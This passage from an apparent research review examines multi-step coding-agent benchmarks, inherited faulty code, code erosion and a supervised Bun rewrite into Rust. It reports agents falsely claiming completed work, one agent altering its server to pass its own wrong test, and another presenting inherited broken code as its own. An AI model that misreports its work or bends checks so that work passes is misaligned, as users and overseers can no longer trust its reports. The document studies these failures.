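Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. One likely reason is that errors carry over. An agent that builds a faulty database in the first step has to add features to it in the second. If the grader retests the old behaviour, a remaining fault is enough to fail the second step.

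But some tasks are also easier than others, so the gap between 70.2% and 14.1% doesn't measure how much damage inherited code does. Suppose an agent passes 90% of the steps in half of its tasks and 10% of the steps in the other half, and that earlier errors have no effect. It would then pass 82% of the steps that follow a pass and 18% of those that follow a failure. It would also solve about 22% of eight-step tasks while passing half of all steps. In this example, differences in task difficulty alone produce figures close to the real ones, which also mix strong models with weak ones.

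Many runs fail early. In the first fifth of the steps, 34.9% of runs had passed everything so far, compared with only 9.0% in the last fifth. The share of steps passed fell much less, from 40.7% to 27.8%.

### Agents that stop early and report success

Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the typical failed step ended with 77 to 93 minutes left. When the same model attempted the same request, steps that passed took about as long as steps that failed.

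Zeng and colleagues investigated why agents stopped by having Claude Opus 5.5 classify the final messages from 2,157 steps, without telling it which steps had passed. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no gaps. In another 26%, it mentioned a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway. Only 3% of the messages gave time as a reason for stopping, and the remaining 19% of failed steps ended without a report.

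Anthropic had noticed the same overconfidence in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *AgentSWE* (2026) lists unsupported claims of completion among the recurring failures of agents that build other agents. Such claims are more informative from some models than from others. When Claude Opus 5.5 reported a step as complete with no gaps, the step failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% for all its steps. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%, so its reports gave a user almost no information about whether a step had succeeded.

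Many of these agents had tested their code, but the tests contained the same mistake as the code. In one task, Qwen 3.8 Max was building an email server. The official specification, in the agent's working folder, gives the order of the arguments for the command that moves a message. The agent had written a test with the order reversed, and it changed the server to pass that test, so the server no longer followed the specification.

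Tests supplied with the task can also cover too little. Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test for a web page layout program but got the size of floats wrong, which are boxes that text flows around. Two of the public tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

The successful runs more often checked their work against something independent. Two agents moving an old Java application to newer tools both upgraded the Guice library, which changed how the application handled two web requests. One compared its version with the original application, saw the difference and undid the upgrade. The other, GPT-6 Astra, didn't make that comparison and failed.

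Few failed steps ran out of time, so a longer limit would probably turn few of them into passes directly. It could still change how agents work, because they can see the timer, and in OWE-Bench the limit affected how many hours agents worked. An evaluator would have to raise the limit to see whether the score changes. Zeng and colleagues tested only one limit per step, and say they can't tell from their runs whether a longer one would help, because failing agents rarely used all the time they had. Qwen 3.8 Max is the most likely to benefit, since 39% of its failed steps came close to the limit.

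### Inheriting work that only looks finished

An agent that wrongly reports success leaves hidden errors for whoever continues the work. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on other agents, using tasks from DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. They collected 198 failed attempts that three cheaper models had submitted as complete. They then gave five other agents the original request and the code from the failed attempt, without warning them that anything was wrong. The same agents also attempted the tasks from the original starting point.

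| Agent, DeepSWE tasks | Original starting point | Another agent's failed work | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 53.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 32.0 |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 20.6 |

The drops are striking because the typical failed attempt on DeepSWE had already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Yet in 59% to 88% of the failed continuations, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start.

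In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash inherited an encryption feature that failed 11 tests the model could pass when it started from scratch. It looked through the changes, ran the project's tests, which passed, and submitted without editing any files. Its final message described the feature as its own work.

Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that agents decide what is left to do from the existing code instead of checking that code against the request. In failed continuations, agents kept 86% to 99% of the inherited lines. No agent started over, although doing so would have given every agent a better chance on these tasks.

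This is stronger evidence that inherited code causes harm than the 70.2% and 14.1% figures, because only the starting code changes while the request, tests and agent stay the same. It doesn't show how large the effect is in an ordinary chain, because the researchers selected only attempts with faults that another model had missed, and the agents had to finish the same request instead of building something new on top. In a chain, starting over would also mean throwing away earlier steps that work.

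### Four other chained benchmarks

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 problems in which the agent starts with an empty folder and chooses its own design. The requests describe only the program's external behavior. *SWE-Chain* (2026) instead follows the release history of nine Python packages, so the agent starts from mature code and each step is one release.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses real projects, but groups related changes into milestones that average 570 lines. A milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the ones it depends on. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes requests that correct or contradict earlier ones, so the agent has to work out which requirements still apply.

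| Benchmark | Chains, steps | After a failed step | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step SWE | 69, 574 | The run continues | 18.5% of runs passed every step |
| SlopCodeBench | 36, 196 | The run continues | 14.8% of steps passed, no chain completed |
| SWE-Chain | 12, 155 | The run continues, with one chance to fix code that won't run | 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour passed |
| SWE-Milestone | 7, 98 | The run continues | Score of 38.0%, with partial credit |
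| EvoCode-Bench | 26, 227 | The run stops | 54.0% of steps passed, best of four attempts |

The last column mixes several measures, so you can't use it to rank the benchmarks by difficulty. The last four benchmarks also tested models from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

Agents in these studies often broke old features while adding new ones. In *SWE-Chain*, Claude Opus 4.7 broke about one working test for every four upgrade tests it passed. On one chain of releases of the testing tool pytest, Claude broke far fewer tests when the request included the expected behaviour and constraints as well as a description of each problem. The share of upgrade tests it passed rose only from 62.6% to 66.1%, but precision, which compares the upgrade tests passed with the old tests broken, rose from 7.8% to 88.1%. A team that wants an agent to preserve existing behaviour evidently needs to describe that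 behaviour.

### The missing control

A low score late in a chain can mean that the agent's earlier code is bad or that the later requests are hard. To separate the two, an evaluator can rerun each step from a correct solution to all earlier steps. If the agent still fails, its own earlier code can't be the cause. Zeng et al. leave this experiment to future work, but Deng et al. and Shen et al. ran it.

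Deng and colleagues report that agents scored above 80% when they started each milestone from the project's real code, compared with at most 38.0% when they built on their own earlier code. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The high scores with the real code show that the milestones themselves were within the agents' ability.

The score combines the share of new tests that pass with a severe penalty for breaking old ones. An average milestone has 17 tests of new behaviour and 6,218 of old behaviour. If an agent passes all 17 but breaks 51 of the others, less than 1%, its score is 41%. The same formula applies to both settings, so the gap does reflect a difference in the agents' results, but a few regressions can cause a large drop in the score. Agents kept implementing new features at a fairly steady rate throughout the chain, while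 the regressions accumulated.

Shen and colleagues also found that agents passed fewer steps when building on their own earlier code than when starting from correct code. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.7% of steps from correct code and 54.0% from its own, and GPT-5.5 passed 74.4% and 52.4%. For most of the 13 agents, the gap was between 22 and 40 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score from correct code, 78.9%, but came third when building on its own.

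This gap is harder to interpret because a run stops at its first failure and scores zero on everything after it. Under this rule, an agent with a 75% chance of passing any step, whether or not the earlier code is its own, would average 31% on a nine-step task with one attempt and 65% with the best of four independent attempts. Real attempts tend to fail at the same places, so the expected score is somewhere in between. The strongest agents scored within that range, at 52% to 54%, so the stopping rule could account for their entire gap.

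Shen and colleagues also report that agents could solve 57% of the failed steps when they started from correct code. At the first step, where both settings start from the same code, agents solved 15% of the failures just by trying again. By the seventh step, the figure was 59%. The increase suggests that inherited code matters, but these counts may include steps that the agents never reached.

The *SWE-Milestone* control and the experiment with failed attempts are good evidence that agents lose many points because of the code they inherit. Neither covers *Multi-step SWE*, whose steps are much larger, so it is unknown how many of those steps Claude Opus 5.5 could pass from a correct start.

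### Does messy code cause the failures?

Orlanski and colleagues measured the code itself as well as its test results. Their measure of erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. They calculate a function's weight as

$$\text{complexity}\times\sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

where complexity counts the separate routes that the program can take through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

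Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, largely because the agent kept adding nearly identical blocks for each new option.

The researchers compared the agents' code with 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the projects, while verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the projects. The agents' code also deteriorated faster, but that comparison is between one step, which may add a whole feature, and one commit, which may change a few lines. The difference in average scores is more convincing, although a new program built from a handful of requests may never get the tidying that a long-lived project does.

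The one experiment that could have shown that tangled code makes later steps fail found that an agent passed fewer steps when told to write cleaner code. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the agent passed 18 of the 196 steps instead of 29. The instruction may have distracted the agent from getting the details right, or tidier code may help only over chains longer than the three to eight steps in these problems. Over chains this short, ordinary errors in what the program does are a more likely cause of failure than tangled code.

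### A rewrite with people in charge

Agents work alone in these benchmarks, but in 2026 Claude completed a much larger job under supervision. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner had estimated that a small team would need a year. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public. The Rust version was soon in use. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside a copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

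The Bun team had originally ruled out a rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner as writing, "Historically, rewrites are a terrible idea." A year without improvements for users was not realistic, so the team had planned to fix Bun's stability problems by enforcing a code style instead.

A rewrite has an unusually clear target because the new version has to do what the old one does. The agent can check its understanding of the task against the old program, which is independent of its own work. freek.dev's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes the Bun port as mechanical and driven by the test suite. That suite already existed, so the agent's misunderstandings could not have shaped it. In FeatureBench, showing the agent the tests raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 10% to 60%, which gives some idea of how much tests can help. A port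 can also keep much of the old program's structure, so the agent has fewer design decisions to make than in SlopCodeBench.

People also directed the work. Willison (2026) calls the Bun rewrite an extremely sophisticated piece of engineering with agents, and mentions trial runs and adversarial review, in which a reviewer looks for faults. A trial run can expose a bad approach before an agent applies it to half a million lines. A reviewer who assumes that something is wrong may help with agents that accept whatever code they find. Nobody repeated the rewrite without the supervision or without the tests, so how much each contributed is unknown. Failed rewrites are also less likely to be written up.

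Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested a simple form of supervision on 61 chained tasks. Agents received new requirements as they worked and were told when their code failed to meet a stated one. The best of 12 models completed 72.1% of the tasks, but across all the models, agents recovered from only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrections. If that holds for larger projects, a supervisor has to do more than tell agents which requirements their code fails to meet.
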